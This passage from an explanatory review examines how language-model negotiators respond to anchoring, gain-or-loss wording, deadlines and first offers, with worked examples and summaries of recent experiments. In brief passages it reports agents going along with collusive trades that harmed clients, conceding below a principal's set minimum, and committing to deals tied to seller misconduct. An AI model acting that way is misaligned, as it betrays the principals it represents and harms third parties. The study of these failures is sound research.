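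A higher maximum does the same. If the cost is 30 and the maximum rises from 60 to 80, the rescaled opening falls from 0.67 to 0.40 and the rescaled final price from 0.60 to 0.36.

The real games resembled this example, because costs varied while many openings stayed at 50. But the openings varied somewhat, so rescaling explains an unknown part of the correlations of 0.78 and 0.91. Comparing only games with similar costs and similar maximums would show how much correlation remains.

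The final prices were also close to the opening offers, which Ríos and colleagues treat as a sign of anchoring. This closeness is not a result of rescaling, but it can still occur without bias. A buyer willing to pay 70 may accept an opening offer of 50 simply because it is a good deal.

### The anchoring index

A correlation also doesn't show how much money is at stake. An experimenter who chooses the openings can measure this with the anchoring index, which Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman introduced in 1995:

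anchoring index = (median result after the high anchor − median result after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose a seller of used laptops opens at $900 in half of the negotiations and $600 in the other half, and the median settlements are $640 and $550. The index is (640 − 550)/(900 − 600) = 0.30. It would be 0 if the opening made no difference and 1 if settlements rose by as much as the openings. If the buyer's first reply did not depend on the opening, settling halfway between the two would give an index of 0.5, and making each later offer the average of the previous two until the offers converged would give 0.33.

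The cost to the principal can rise while the index falls. If the seller opened at $2,100 instead of $900 and the median settlement rose to $700, the index would be only 0.10, but the buyer would pay $150 more than with the $600 opening, up from $90 more. The index also covers only completed deals, so an experimenter should check whether extreme openings make some buyers walk away.

Studies of human estimates have found average indices of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. The 1995 study reported 0.49, while *Fooling with facts* (2019), a large online experiment, reported 0.61. In the online experiment, the numbers usually contained information about past values of the quantity people were estimating, which probably raised the index. People may have been using this information, so the higher index does not mean they were more biased.

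*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses the index to decide whether a language model is anchored. The researchers ask each question 100 times with a high number and 100 times with a low one. They count the effect as obvious if the two sets of answers differ significantly and the index is above 0.4. The laptop buyers would fall below this threshold. The paper's version of the index also drops the minus sign from negative results, so a model whose answers moved away from the numbers could count as anchored.

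No single threshold can separate anchoring from inference, because the justified change in a counteroffer varies from case to case. The buyer in the two-seller example was fully rational, but his index would be 1.25, because he raised his counteroffer by $100 when the opening rose by $80.

How far the asking price should move a buyer's estimate also depends on how much the buyer already knows. Suppose a buyer's estimate of an item's value has a standard deviation of $50, and the buyer treats the asking price as a noisy estimate of the same value with a standard deviation of $100. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the buyer should give the asking price a weight of 50²/(50² + 100²) = 0.2. If the buyer's own estimate had a standard deviation of $200, the weight should be 0.8. An index of 0.30 would mean that the better-informed buyer overreacted to the asking price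 and the other underreacted.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) reports an estimation experiment with the same ambiguity. Anchors had no effect on the estimates that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B gave for known facts, but its estimates of invented quantities followed them almost completely. Bose points out that the second result could be rational, since the anchor was the only information the model had about something that does not exist.

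A model's confidence seems to affect how easily it is anchored, separately from what it knows. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Owusu and Feldman in which models with low confidence were susceptible to anchors even when they were accurate, and confident models could resist anchors even when they were wrong. Low confidence can justify moving further towards useful information, but a model has no good reason to move towards an arbitrary number, however uncertain it is.

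### How to separate anchoring from inference

A sound test of anchoring in negotiation would combine four features:

- The experimenter draws the opening price at random, so it cannot depend on the seller's cost, the choice of model or its bargaining style.
- Both sides keep the same reservation values in every run, which also removes the problem with rescaling.
- A program plays the counterparty, so a high opening does not bring tougher bargaining with it.
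- The model sees the same number in two forms, once as useful information and once as something irrelevant to the item.

Even when the opening price is random, a buyer may still infer something from it, because a buyer who doesn't know it is random will reasonably treat it as a real asking price. Comparing responses to useful and irrelevant numbers addresses this problem, since a rational negotiator would respond only to the useful ones.

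Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared two ways of presenting an anchor on 50 factual questions. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer, and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt said the number came from an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the true answer was higher or lower. The other attributed the same number to a "reliable reference source". Jhang calculated an index for each version from the logarithms of the estimates and anchors, which puts questions about large and small quantities on the same scale.

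If the true answer were 600, the numbers would be 900 and 400. A model that answered 630 and 570 after seeing them as random numbers would have an index of ln(630/570)/ln(900/400), or about 0.12. If it answered 780 and 480 after seeing the same numbers from the reliable source, its index would be about 0.60. Jhang calls the difference between the two indices, here 0.48, source selectivity. It shows whether a model distinguishes between sources, but not whether its answers are right. The 900 and 400 are both wrong by design, and a model that knows the answer can reasonably ignore them.

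A seller's offer is harder to make irrelevant, because the buyer can accept it and will hardly ever pay more than that. An experimenter could instead keep the asking price constant and add a random number elsewhere, such as a stock number in the item's description.

If a scripted seller makes the same later offers after both openings, its first concession is much larger when it starts at $900, and the buyer may interpret that as weakness. If it makes equal concessions instead, its later offers are also higher after the $900 opening. Running both versions would show whether the result depends on how the later offers are set.

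*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang et al., 2026) has some of the features needed to separate bias from inference. Its scripted counterparty bases its first price on its reservation value and a random harshness setting hidden from the tested model. Without this randomness, the model could almost work out the reservation value from the first price. Comparing runs that differ only in harshness would show how much the opening changes the deal. Part of that change could still be inference, because the model has to guess whether a high price means a harsh opening or a high reservation value.

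### What the instructed-seller experiment tests

Takenami and colleagues ran an experiment with some of these features. They told sellers to open above their target price and compared the same items with and without that instruction, so neither differences between items nor rescaling can explain why prices rose on average.

However, Takenami and colleagues let the seller choose the opening offer. Xia and colleagues had set the anchor at a fixed multiple of the target price in a 2024 experiment, and Takenami and colleagues wanted results that did not depend on one multiple. This makes the test more general, but it leaves no controlled difference in openings from which to calculate an index.

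In their apartment example, the final price rose by more than the opening offer did, which would give an index of 1.5. A simple pull towards the opening offer cannot have such a large effect.

The instruction to anchor stayed in the seller's prompt for the whole negotiation, so some of the rise may have come from smaller concessions later. Replacing the seller after the first offer with one that had never seen the instruction would help separate the effect of the opening offer from that of later concessions.

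The buyer's instructions also gave a target price but no maximum, so it had to judge what was acceptable from the description, its target and the seller's offers. It could reasonably infer from a higher asking price that the apartment was worth more or that the seller would not go much lower. If the prompt had included a maximum, the buyer could still have learned about the seller's limit from the opening offer, but would have had no reason to go above that maximum.

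Warning the buyer that the seller has inflated its opening removes some of this justification, since the buyer should then discount the offer. Warned buyers still paid more than baseline buyers in all four self-play pairings, which suggests that inference does not fully explain the effect. But the warned buyers did not know how large the inflation was, and they faced the same instructed seller for the rest of the negotiation.

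## Wording an offer as a gain or a loss

A counterparty can also change how it describes a price without changing the price itself. Suppose the camera's seller has listed it at $600 and a dealer has offered her $400. A buyer who offers $500 can describe this as $100 more than the dealer would pay or $100 less than her list price. Both descriptions are true, and she would get $500 either way. If she would accept the offer after the first description but refuse it after the second, she shows a framing effect, because her choice depends on how the same outcome is worded.

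### Reference points and loss aversion

Kahneman and Tversky explained such reversals in 1979 with prospect theory. People judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point, such as what they own now or a price they have in mind. They also give a loss more weight than an equal gain, a tendency known as loss aversion. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated a formula for the value *v* of gaining or losing *x* dollars:

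- for a gain, *v* = *x*^0.88
- for a loss, *v* = −2.25 × *x*^0.88

The exponent of 0.88 makes each further dollar matter slightly less than the one before, and the factor of 2.25 makes a loss count 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. If the seller's reference point is the dealer's $400, an offer of $500 is a gain of $100 and counts as about +58. If her reference point is the $600 list price, the same offer is a loss of $100 and counts as about −129.

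The formula also predicts that she will find it harder to concede when she thinks in losses. If she comes down from $520 to $500, her gain over the dealer's offer shrinks from $120 to $100, a drop of about 10 units of value. If she measures from the list price instead, her loss grows from $80 to $100, a drop of about 23 units.

Thinking in losses can make holding out more attractive too. Say she can take $500 now or refuse, with an even chance of selling for $600 later and an even chance of ending up with the dealer's $400. Both choices average $500. Measured from $400, the sure sale is worth 58 and holding out is worth 53, so she sells. Measured from $600, the sure sale is worth −129 and holding out −119, so she refuses and risks an impasse. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this example ignores.)

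When she measures from $600, the factor of 2.25 multiplies both options, so her decision to hold out comes from the exponent alone. A model could therefore gamble on losses without being especially reluctant to concede, or the other way round.

### Framing in human negotiations

Max Bazerman, Thomas Magliozzi and Margaret Neale tested these ideas on human negotiators in 1985. In a simulated market, some participants saw their payoffs as profits, and others saw the same payoffs as expenses. Those who saw profits conceded more and completed more deals. *The influence of own cognitive and other's communicated gain or loss frame* (1992) likewise summarizes the earlier work as showing that negotiators cooperate more when they see their possible outcomes as gains. Schweitzer and DeChurch (2001), in *Linking Frames in Negotiations*, found that loss-framed negotiators also focused more on winning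 and on the task.

A seller who concedes less can still come out ahead if she closes enough sales. If a gain-framed seller closes 90% of her sales at $500 and a loss-framed seller closes 70% at $520, their average gains over the dealer's $400 are $90 and $84. With a closing rate of 80%, the loss-framed seller would average $96. An experiment therefore has to report both prices and impasses to show which frame served the principal better.

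The other side's frame also matters, but predictions about its effect conflict. The 1992 paper argues that negotiators communicate their frames and influence each other by doing so. A negotiator who hears a lot about losses might start to think in losses too, and concede less. But *Effects of gain-loss frames in negotiation* (1994) reports an experiment with 107 undergraduates in which participants saw an opponent as more cooperative when the opponent had a loss frame. A concession may look more generous if the other side seems to take a loss by making it, and the listener could then concede more. It is therefore unclear from human results how a language model would respond to loss wording from a counterparty.

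### Single choices and advice

The two largest recent experiments on language models test choices and advice outside negotiation. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models four problems with 600 units at risk. In one, an outbreak threatens 600 people. A safe program saves 200 for certain, and a risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. The loss version describes the same safe program as 400 certain deaths. The other three problems, about a reserve fund, equipment in a storm and a forest in a wildfire, also came in both wordings.

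The researchers measured the gap between the percentage of safe choices under gain wording and under loss wording. With no further information, this gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 always took the safe option under gain wording but only 38% of the time under loss wording.

In other runs, before deciding, a model could read some of seven information cards on matters such as cost, timing, reliability and the worst case. It saw only the cards' names and chose up to two, three or four to read. The table shows the gap in percentage points.

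| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The cards nearly eliminated the gap for GPT-4.1, but GPT-4o-mini's gap grew. Almost all of GPT-4.1's remaining gap came from the sentence about 400 people dying. Without the outbreak problem, its gap was at most 1 point whenever it could read cards.

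The gaps may have shrunk for reasons other than information making the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, such as extra side effects or a later start. These could move a model that had leaned towards the gamble under loss wording to the safe option, which would shrink the gap by itself. The cards also described outcomes as both gains and losses, and the runs with cards used a different prompt format. Chandramouli and Gernand point out all of these problems. The problems make GPT-4o-mini's result more striking, because with up to four cards it still chose the safe option only 34% of the time under loss wording.

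All six models answered without a reasoning step. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, also from 2026, in which wording affected the risky choices of conversational models but not those of reasoning models.

Advice may be harder to protect from framing effects. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 decisions about healthcare, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. They gave each decision a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome and stated that chance as either the chance of success or the chance of not succeeding. Seven models had to recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain".

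Rewording an offer from a gain to a loss changed the recommendation in 32.4% of 6,644 cases. The recommendation moved from uncertain to no in 1,301 cases and from yes to uncertain in another 681. Together these make up 92% of the changes, so loss wording mostly made the advice one step more negative. Only 0.63% of cases flipped between yes and no.

GPT-4o-mini changed its advice most often, in 63.3% of cases, and Qwen3-VL-235B least often, in 21.6%. Qwen3-VL-235B wrote out long reasoning before it answered, and GPT-5 still changed its advice in 33.4% of cases. These results fit poorly with the finding that reasoning models ignore wording in risky choices. The tasks may explain the difference. When a gamble has exact odds, a model can calculate that both options save 200 people on average, but it can't calculate whether a 60% chance of success is high enough to recommend a treatment.

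Neither experiment includes bargaining, so neither measures prices, concessions or impasses. A negotiator that becomes uncertain about an offer might ask for another round, which may do little harm, but one that goes from being uncertain to rejecting it might end the talks.

### Wording inside deals and markets

Few studies appear to have directly tested gain and loss wording between bargaining models. The closest is a supply-contract experiment that Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) describe in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*. A manufacturer might charge a retailer $4 a unit plus a fixed fee of $12, so that four units cost $28. It could present the same contract as a quantity discount, with an average price of $4 + $12/*q* per unit for *q* units, so that four units cost $7 each, or $28 in total.

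In 2008, Ho and Zhang found that people achieved a larger joint profit with the discount wording. When the contract listed the fixed fee separately, the fee stood out and human retailers rejected more contracts. Loss aversion may be one reason, since a separate fee looks like a loss that the retailer must accept before earning anything.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao repeated the experiment with 11 language models in both roles but gave two inconsistent accounts of the results. In one, all models except LLaMA-3B, Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B reproduce the human effect. The other adds GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-70B to the exceptions.

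As a manufacturer, GPT-4o-mini raised its unit price from 4.18 to 6.45 when it had to write the contract as a discount. As a retailer, it set prices further from the profit-maximizing ones under the discount wording. The discount formula apparently made the calculation harder, so a change in wording can affect a deal without any loss aversion. Retailers in the experiment could only accept or reject a contract, not make a counteroffer.

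*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports a test in which errors are easier to identify. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. The model bidders underbid by an average of 2.67 with ordinary instructions, 3.44 with loss wording and 2.51 with gain wording. Loss wording made the underbidding worse, although a simple application of loss aversion would predict the opposite. None of the wordings improved bidding consistently.

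A counterparty's wording had a larger effect in *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), where another market participant repeatedly asked a simulated trading agent to go along with collusive trades. Loss wording made the agent 15 percentage points more likely to comply, while gain wording had no detectable effect. The loss effect shrank by 6.3 points with each later request. The trades harmed clients by triggering their standing orders to sell, which makes this resemble an exploit. But agreeing to a harmful request is a different decision from accepting a price, and resistance to one may not carry over to the other.

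*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) varied whether agents' arguments concerned an individual or a group. This changed the messages as intended but made no significant difference to the outcomes. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect of about $5.66 per game, so any effect it missed should be fairly small. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) reports clearer effects from emotional wording, with changes in deal rates, prices and concessions across five models. Its prompts assigned an emotion to the buyer or the seller, so they may have changed how that negotiator bargained as well as what the other side read.

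### Role and relationship wording

A principal's instructions can also act as a frame. Liang and Xu cite an experiment by Liu and Ning (2025) in which the wording of roles and relationships changed how models divided the surplus between supply-chain parties. They also cite Hasija and Castillo (2025), who found that buyer agents outperformed supplier agents through anchoring.

Liang and Xu's prompts differ by role. The buyer's instructions describe its knowledge of demand as a "private advantage", and the seller's describe the lack of it as an "information disadvantage". Both descriptions are accurate, but a seller told of its disadvantage might settle for less. Liang and Xu did not test these phrases, and they caution that their surplus shares reflect the prompts they used.

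They tested what happens when negotiators exchange only numbers. GPT-5-mini buyers got 51.3% of the surplus, up from 41.9%, while outcomes for the stronger Gemini models shifted in favor of sellers. Messages evidently affect the split, but removing them also removes information and persuasion, so we cannot attribute the change to framing alone.

A negotiator often has good reason to respond to wording about a relationship. If a firm tells its negotiator that the supplier is a long-term partner, a generous deal today may protect future business. The same words deserve more suspicion when they come from the supplier, which benefits from any generosity.

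### When wording carries information

Two descriptions with equivalent numbers do not always mean the same thing. "200 people are saved" could mean that at least 200 survive, while "400 people will die" specifies what happens to the other 400. Chandramouli and Gernand accept that readers may not take the two versions of their outbreak problem as exact complements. A model that makes different choices in the two versions could be interpreting the sentences differently, which would not be a mistake.

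Contract terms raise a similar problem. A retailer might owe a fixed fee even if it orders nothing, whereas a quantity discount normally applies only to units it buys. The two forms were economically equivalent in the experiment, but a real negotiator would be right to check whether they are.

The choice of words can also reveal what the speaker cares about. A patient who asks about a 20% chance of failure may be more worried about failure than one who asks about an 80% chance of success, so more cautious advice could suit that patient better. This reasoning applies only when the principal chose the words, because a counterparty's wording isn't evidence of what the principal wants.

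The wording of an offer may still be evidence about the counterparty. A buyer who compares his $500 with the dealer's $400 shows that he knows the seller's outside option. She might reasonably expect him to resist a much higher price, which could change her next counteroffer. But if $500 is his final offer, predicting his next move no longer helps her. She should compare the $500 with the $400 she would otherwise get, regardless of how he describes it.

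### A direct test

Final offers would therefore give the clearest evidence. A program could play the camera's buyer and make the same offers in every run, ending with a final $500. Its messages would always mention both the dealer's $400 and the $600 list price, then describe the $500 as either a $100 gain over the $400 or a $100 loss from the $600. If each message mentioned only one of the two prices, any difference in responses could come from anchoring rather than framing.

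The seller's instructions could vary in the same way. Half would describe every dollar above $400 as profit, and half would describe every dollar below $600 as a loss. Combining the two changes would separate the effect of the negotiator's own frame from the effect of the frame of the offers it receives, as the human experiments tried to do. The earlier rounds would show whether loss wording reduces concessions. Some runs should end with an offer of $380, which the seller should refuse under either wording.

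Such a test would need only about 390 negotiations per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in acceptance from 60% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Each additional refusal of the final $500 offer would cost the principal $100, because only the dealer's offer would remain.

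## Deadlines, urgency and taking the first offer

A negotiator with an acceptable offer has to decide whether to take it or keep bargaining. If the camera's seller turns down $500 and asks for $520, the buyer may pay more or buy elsewhere. A deadline affects her decision because it limits how long she can wait. The seller can also try to influence that decision just by telling her that time is short.

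People tend to settle just before a deadline. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker described this deadline effect in bargaining experiments in 1988. According to the wider research on people summarized in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), negotiators concede more as a deadline approaches, and those who care only about their own result often end up with a poor deal or none.

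A negotiator with an hour left loses little by refusing an offer, because the other side can still improve it. Once there is no time for a reply, refusing leaves only the outside option, so any offer even slightly better than that is worth accepting.

### What delay costs

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how two rational parties would divide a surplus if they took turns making offers and each round of delay made a deal worth less to them. A discount factor measures this loss. With a factor of 0.9, a dollar gained one round later is worth 90 cents now. If *p* is the proposer's discount factor and *r* is the responder's, the proposer's share is

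(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

The proposer gets this share by offering the responder exactly what waiting is worth to them. Let *x* be the proposer's share now and *y* the share the responder would get by refusing and proposing in the next round. Getting *y* next round is worth *ry* to the responder today, so *x* = 1 − *ry*. The same reasoning applied to the next round gives *y* = 1 − *px*, and substituting this into the first equation gives the formula.

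If both factors are 0.9, the proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or 53%. If the responder's factor is only 0.4, the proposer gets 0.6/0.64, or 94%. With the camera's $200 surplus and the seller proposing, the price would be about $505 in the first case and $587.50 in the second. The hurried buyer is right to accept $587.50, which gains him $12.50. If he refused, he could gain $31.25 as the next proposer, but the delay would reduce its value to the same $12.50.

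Now suppose the buyer is patient, but the seller falsely claims that someone else is about to take the camera. If the buyer's negotiator believes her and accepts $587.50, the buyer still gains $12.50. By refusing, he could have gained about $105 in the next round, which is worth $95 to him after the delay, so the invented deadline costs him about $82.

If the claim were true, accepting could be the right choice. A 60% chance of losing the camera before the next round reduces the expected value of waiting by 60%, as a discount factor of 0.4 does. A negotiator therefore has to judge how likely the claim is to be true.

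In their supply-contract negotiations, Liang and Xu told each model both sides' discount factors, so neither side could bluff about its patience. The buyer's share of the surplus moved in the direction theory predicts, but by much less.

| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Buyer's share between models | Buyer's share in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 70.9% | about 91% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 40.2% | about 13% |

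Reversing the two factors changed the buyer's share by 31 percentage points, compared with 78 in the computed equilibrium. All nine models stayed closer to an even split than the equilibrium did. Because each model played itself, the results don't show whether the patient side demanded too little or the hurried side conceded too little.

Liang and Xu report that announced patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the surplus was divided. That is only 13.8% of all the variation, because the four factors in the analysis (patience, the buyer's demand, who opened and the model's capability tier) together explained 15.4%. The analysis left out which company made the model, so the 90% figure doesn't show that patience mattered more than the choice of model. The buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models and 70% for Alibaba's.

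The models were also slow to settle. Their contracts captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before discounting, but only 66.2% after it, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. The models lost much more from delay than from inefficient terms. Without discounting, the average negotiation grew from 3.39 rounds to 4.02.

A principal could give its negotiator a discount factor different from its own. For principals whose true factor was 0.9, all nine models did best as sellers, on average, when the prompt gave the true value. As buyers, five of the nine did better with a lower value. Faster settlement may be part of the reason, since buyers with a factor of 0.7 settled in 3.09 rounds on average. But the prompts also gave the same figure to the counterparty, which had no reason to doubt it. A firm that changed only its own negotiator's prompt might get a different result.

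### Bargaining against a clock

Liang and Xu's models knew the cost of each round, but a negotiator with a real-time deadline has to keep track of time. Sehgal and colleagues tested this with two copies of a model, playing a hiring manager and a job candidate, who negotiated over seven terms, including salary, start date, location and vacation. Each side had a private table of points for every choice and an outside option worth 4,500 points. Vacation was worth more to the candidate and the start date more to the manager, so both could gain by trading.

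The researchers set a limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds and stated it once, at the beginning. The models had no clock. Each message used up time as if spoken aloud at 150 words a minute, and the prompts explained this rule. Messages from GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT when the experiment began, averaged 93 words, or about 37 seconds of speech. The 240-second limit therefore left room for about six messages.

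In a second condition, each message from the other side came with a note such as "137 seconds left". Both conditions had 100 negotiations for each time limit. The deal rates for GPT-5.1-chat-latest were as follows.

| Time limit | Limit stated once | Remaining time shown every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All three | 4% | 32% |

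The offers barely changed. In both conditions, the first offers were worth about 20,000 points to the two sides together, more than twice their combined outside options. The main change was that the models became more willing to accept. The share of messages that ended in agreement rose from 0.6% to 4.5%. For offers of the same value under the same time limit, the odds of acceptance were more than six times as high.

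When the limit was five to nine messages in total rather than a set time, the same model reached agreement in 98% to 100% of negotiations. The timed negotiations without a countdown averaged 6.7 messages, so most of them had enough turns for a deal. The comparison is not exact, because a limit on messages doesn't penalize long ones and is easier to track than elapsed time.

Another version replaced the countdown with the words "Deadline approaching--act with urgency," which appeared at every turn after the opening message, whether minutes or seconds remained. This version produced more deals than the countdown at every time limit, although the difference was statistically significant only at 360 seconds and for the three limits combined. GPT-5.1-chat-latest evidently needed a prompt to act on the deadline, and could settle without being told how much time remained.

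Other models varied widely. The next table gives their deal rates averaged over the three time limits.

| Model | Limit stated once | Remaining time shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, highest reasoning | 0.0% | 1.3% |
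| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0.0% | 3.0% |

The countdown produced a statistically significant improvement in five of ten configurations, including GPT-5.1-chat-latest. Some of the other five were too slow for a fair test. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B spent so long reasoning that they exchanged only about two messages per negotiation.

Sehgal and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed because it negotiated poorly, but its long messages may also have contributed. When run without reasoning and with no countdown, it wrote about 208 words per message. A message of that length took 83 seconds at the simulated speaking rate, and negotiations averaged only 2.9 messages.

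Repeating the deadline should have helped if the models had forgotten it. A reminder of the total time at every turn raised GPT-4.1's deal rate from 40.0% to 47.3% and GPT-5.1-chat-latest's from 2.3% to 6.7%, but lowered GPT-5-mini's from 19.0% to 16.3%. All three models had higher deal rates with the countdown than with the reminder.

The researchers also told models that, before each reply, they should estimate the elapsed time from the word count. They ran this test with new baselines in May 2026, months after the original experiment.

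| Model | Limit stated once | Remaining time shown | Told to track time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 70.3% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 35.3% | 14.3% |

Tracking time helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than an accurate countdown did, but it did not help GPT-5-mini. Even without simulated speaking time, GPT-5-mini reached agreement in only 21% to 60% of negotiations in which it had to track time, compared with 95% to 98% of ordinary negotiations, so the simulated speaking time was not the cause of the gap.

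A higher deal rate does not show that the cues benefited each principal. Both sides received the same cue, and the reported payoffs combine the two sides, so they cannot distinguish a deal that favored the manager over the candidate from an even one. People might also run out of time if they heard the limit only once, but the experiment had no human participants to test this.

### False deadlines and expiring offers

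A counterparty could easily imitate the urgency phrase, since it contained no information about time and the model received it together with the other side's message. But in the experiment, the researchers supplied the phrase and the deadline was real, so the results don't show whether a model would respond the same way to a counterparty with an obvious reason to rush it.

Sellers have long used claims of urgency on people. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives familiar examples, such as "time-limited" offers and rival buyers who are "coming back this afternoon". It also cites the argument that a time limit does not necessarily create time pressure. GPT-5.1-chat-latest seems to be an example, since it kept bargaining under a real limit until time ran out.

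*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested false deadlines by having 17 open-weight models negotiate refunds, bills, deposits and sales against a scripted counterparty. Each of 205 test situations came in several versions. In one, the counterparty claimed that its offer was about to expire, although the offer would keep improving. In the control version, the counterparty was cooperative and followed the same schedule of concessions, so only the wording differed.

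To succeed, a model had to reach a deal within its principal's instructions, or walk away if no such deal existed. It also had to respect the principal's limit, obtain any required approval and keep private information private. The false deadline did not change the success rate, to the nearest percentage point (*p* = 0.75). Violations of these duties rose by one point, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.25). By comparison, a low opening offer followed by slow concessions cut the success rate by seven points.

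This is fairly good evidence that the false deadline did not make the models accept forbidden terms or skip a required approval. It is weaker evidence about the deadline's effect on price, because a deal at the principal's limit can count as a success just like a much better one. If a false deadline made the camera's buyer pay $590 instead of $505, he would still be within his $600 limit. Liu's main comparison of tactics does not report how the surplus changed.

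The models also ran with reasoning turned off or set low, and the test did not include the leading commercial models. So the test doesn't show whether the models that Sehgal and colleagues tested respond to urgency in the same way.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) defines capitulation as giving up a principal's stated position under pressure, including false urgency. In the paper's example, a buyer offers $11,500 in cash today for a used car and mentions two other cars to see that afternoon. The seller's negotiator accepts, although the seller had set a minimum of $12,000. The example doesn't show how often this happens, and the paper's main breakdown of errors doesn't isolate the effect of a deadline, because it covers leaks, revealed limits and excessive refusals.

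Pressure can also come from the principal's instructions. *BazaarBench* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace in which language models trade for consumers. Deadline pressure increased the number of deals they committed to from 1,457 to 1,921. The share of completed purchases linked to a seller's misconduct, such as promising the same item to someone else, rose from 14% to 19%. This share rose by about ten percentage points in the markets built around DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, but did not rise in the GPT-5.5 market.

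More deals therefore came with more unreliable sellers in two of these markets. The deadline may not explain all of the change, because the models under pressure, unlike the other models, were apparently also told to meet trading targets.

### First-proposal bias

Some models stop early even without a deadline. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which assistant models shopped for customers and service models represented restaurants or building contractors. An assistant could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive proposals and pay for one. It was told to find the cheapest business that met all the customer's requirements.

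The assistants chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a 4.5-fold advantage for replying first, compared with the 10- to 30-fold advantage that Bansal and colleagues describe.

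A separate test varied the order of three identical businesses in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position almost equally often. Qwen3-4B favored the business listed last, choosing it 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors. A general preference for the first item on a list therefore can't explain why the stronger models prefer early proposals.

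Bansal and colleagues call this preference anchoring, but they also describe the assistants as accepting the first satisfactory offer without really comparing alternatives, which is a different error. Suppose three sellers quote the camera's buyer $560, $540 and $510, in that order. A negotiator that accepts anything under $600 pays $560 and never considers the other quotes. An anchored negotiator might wait for all three and still pay too much, because the $560 quote makes $510 look too good to haggle over.

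To test whether models prefer the earliest proposal because they stop too soon, an experimenter could hold back all the proposals until the last one arrives and then show them together in random order. If the preference disappeared, stopping too soon was the cause. The experimenter could then test for anchoring by changing the first price and keeping the others fixed.

Accepting the first proposal can also be sensible when the buyer would lose a lot by waiting. Suppose each new quote for the camera is equally likely to be anywhere from $500 to $600, and the buyer can always return to an earlier one. If he already has a quote of $560, another has a 60% chance of being lower and would then save him $30 on average, so it is worth $18. If he has a quote of $520, another is worth 20% of $10, or $2. If he values the time and effort of getting a quote at $2, he should keep looking until he has one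 of $520 or less.

The selection rates therefore do not show how much money the assistants lost. If the competing proposals were equally good, accepting the first one cost the customer nothing. Another test gives stronger evidence of harm. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit (the value of what they bought minus the price) fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

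The researchers suspect that early acceptance contributed to these losses, because a longer list makes it more likely that the first proposal comes from an unsuitable business. But most models also contacted only a small fraction of the available businesses, and the longer lists may have confused them. The test did not separate these causes.

Taking the first offer would probably do more harm in haggling, where a first offer usually leaves room for improvement. Liu tested a simple program that always accepted the counterparty's first offer, and it broke the principal's limit in 99% of scenarios.

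## How reservation values leak and what a leak costs

A negotiator that ignores false deadlines and turns down poor first offers can still lose money by revealing its principal's limit. If the camera's buyer learns that the seller would take $400, he has little reason to offer more. The seller's negotiator needs this figure to decide which offers to refuse, but has to keep it out of its messages.

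### Four kinds of leak

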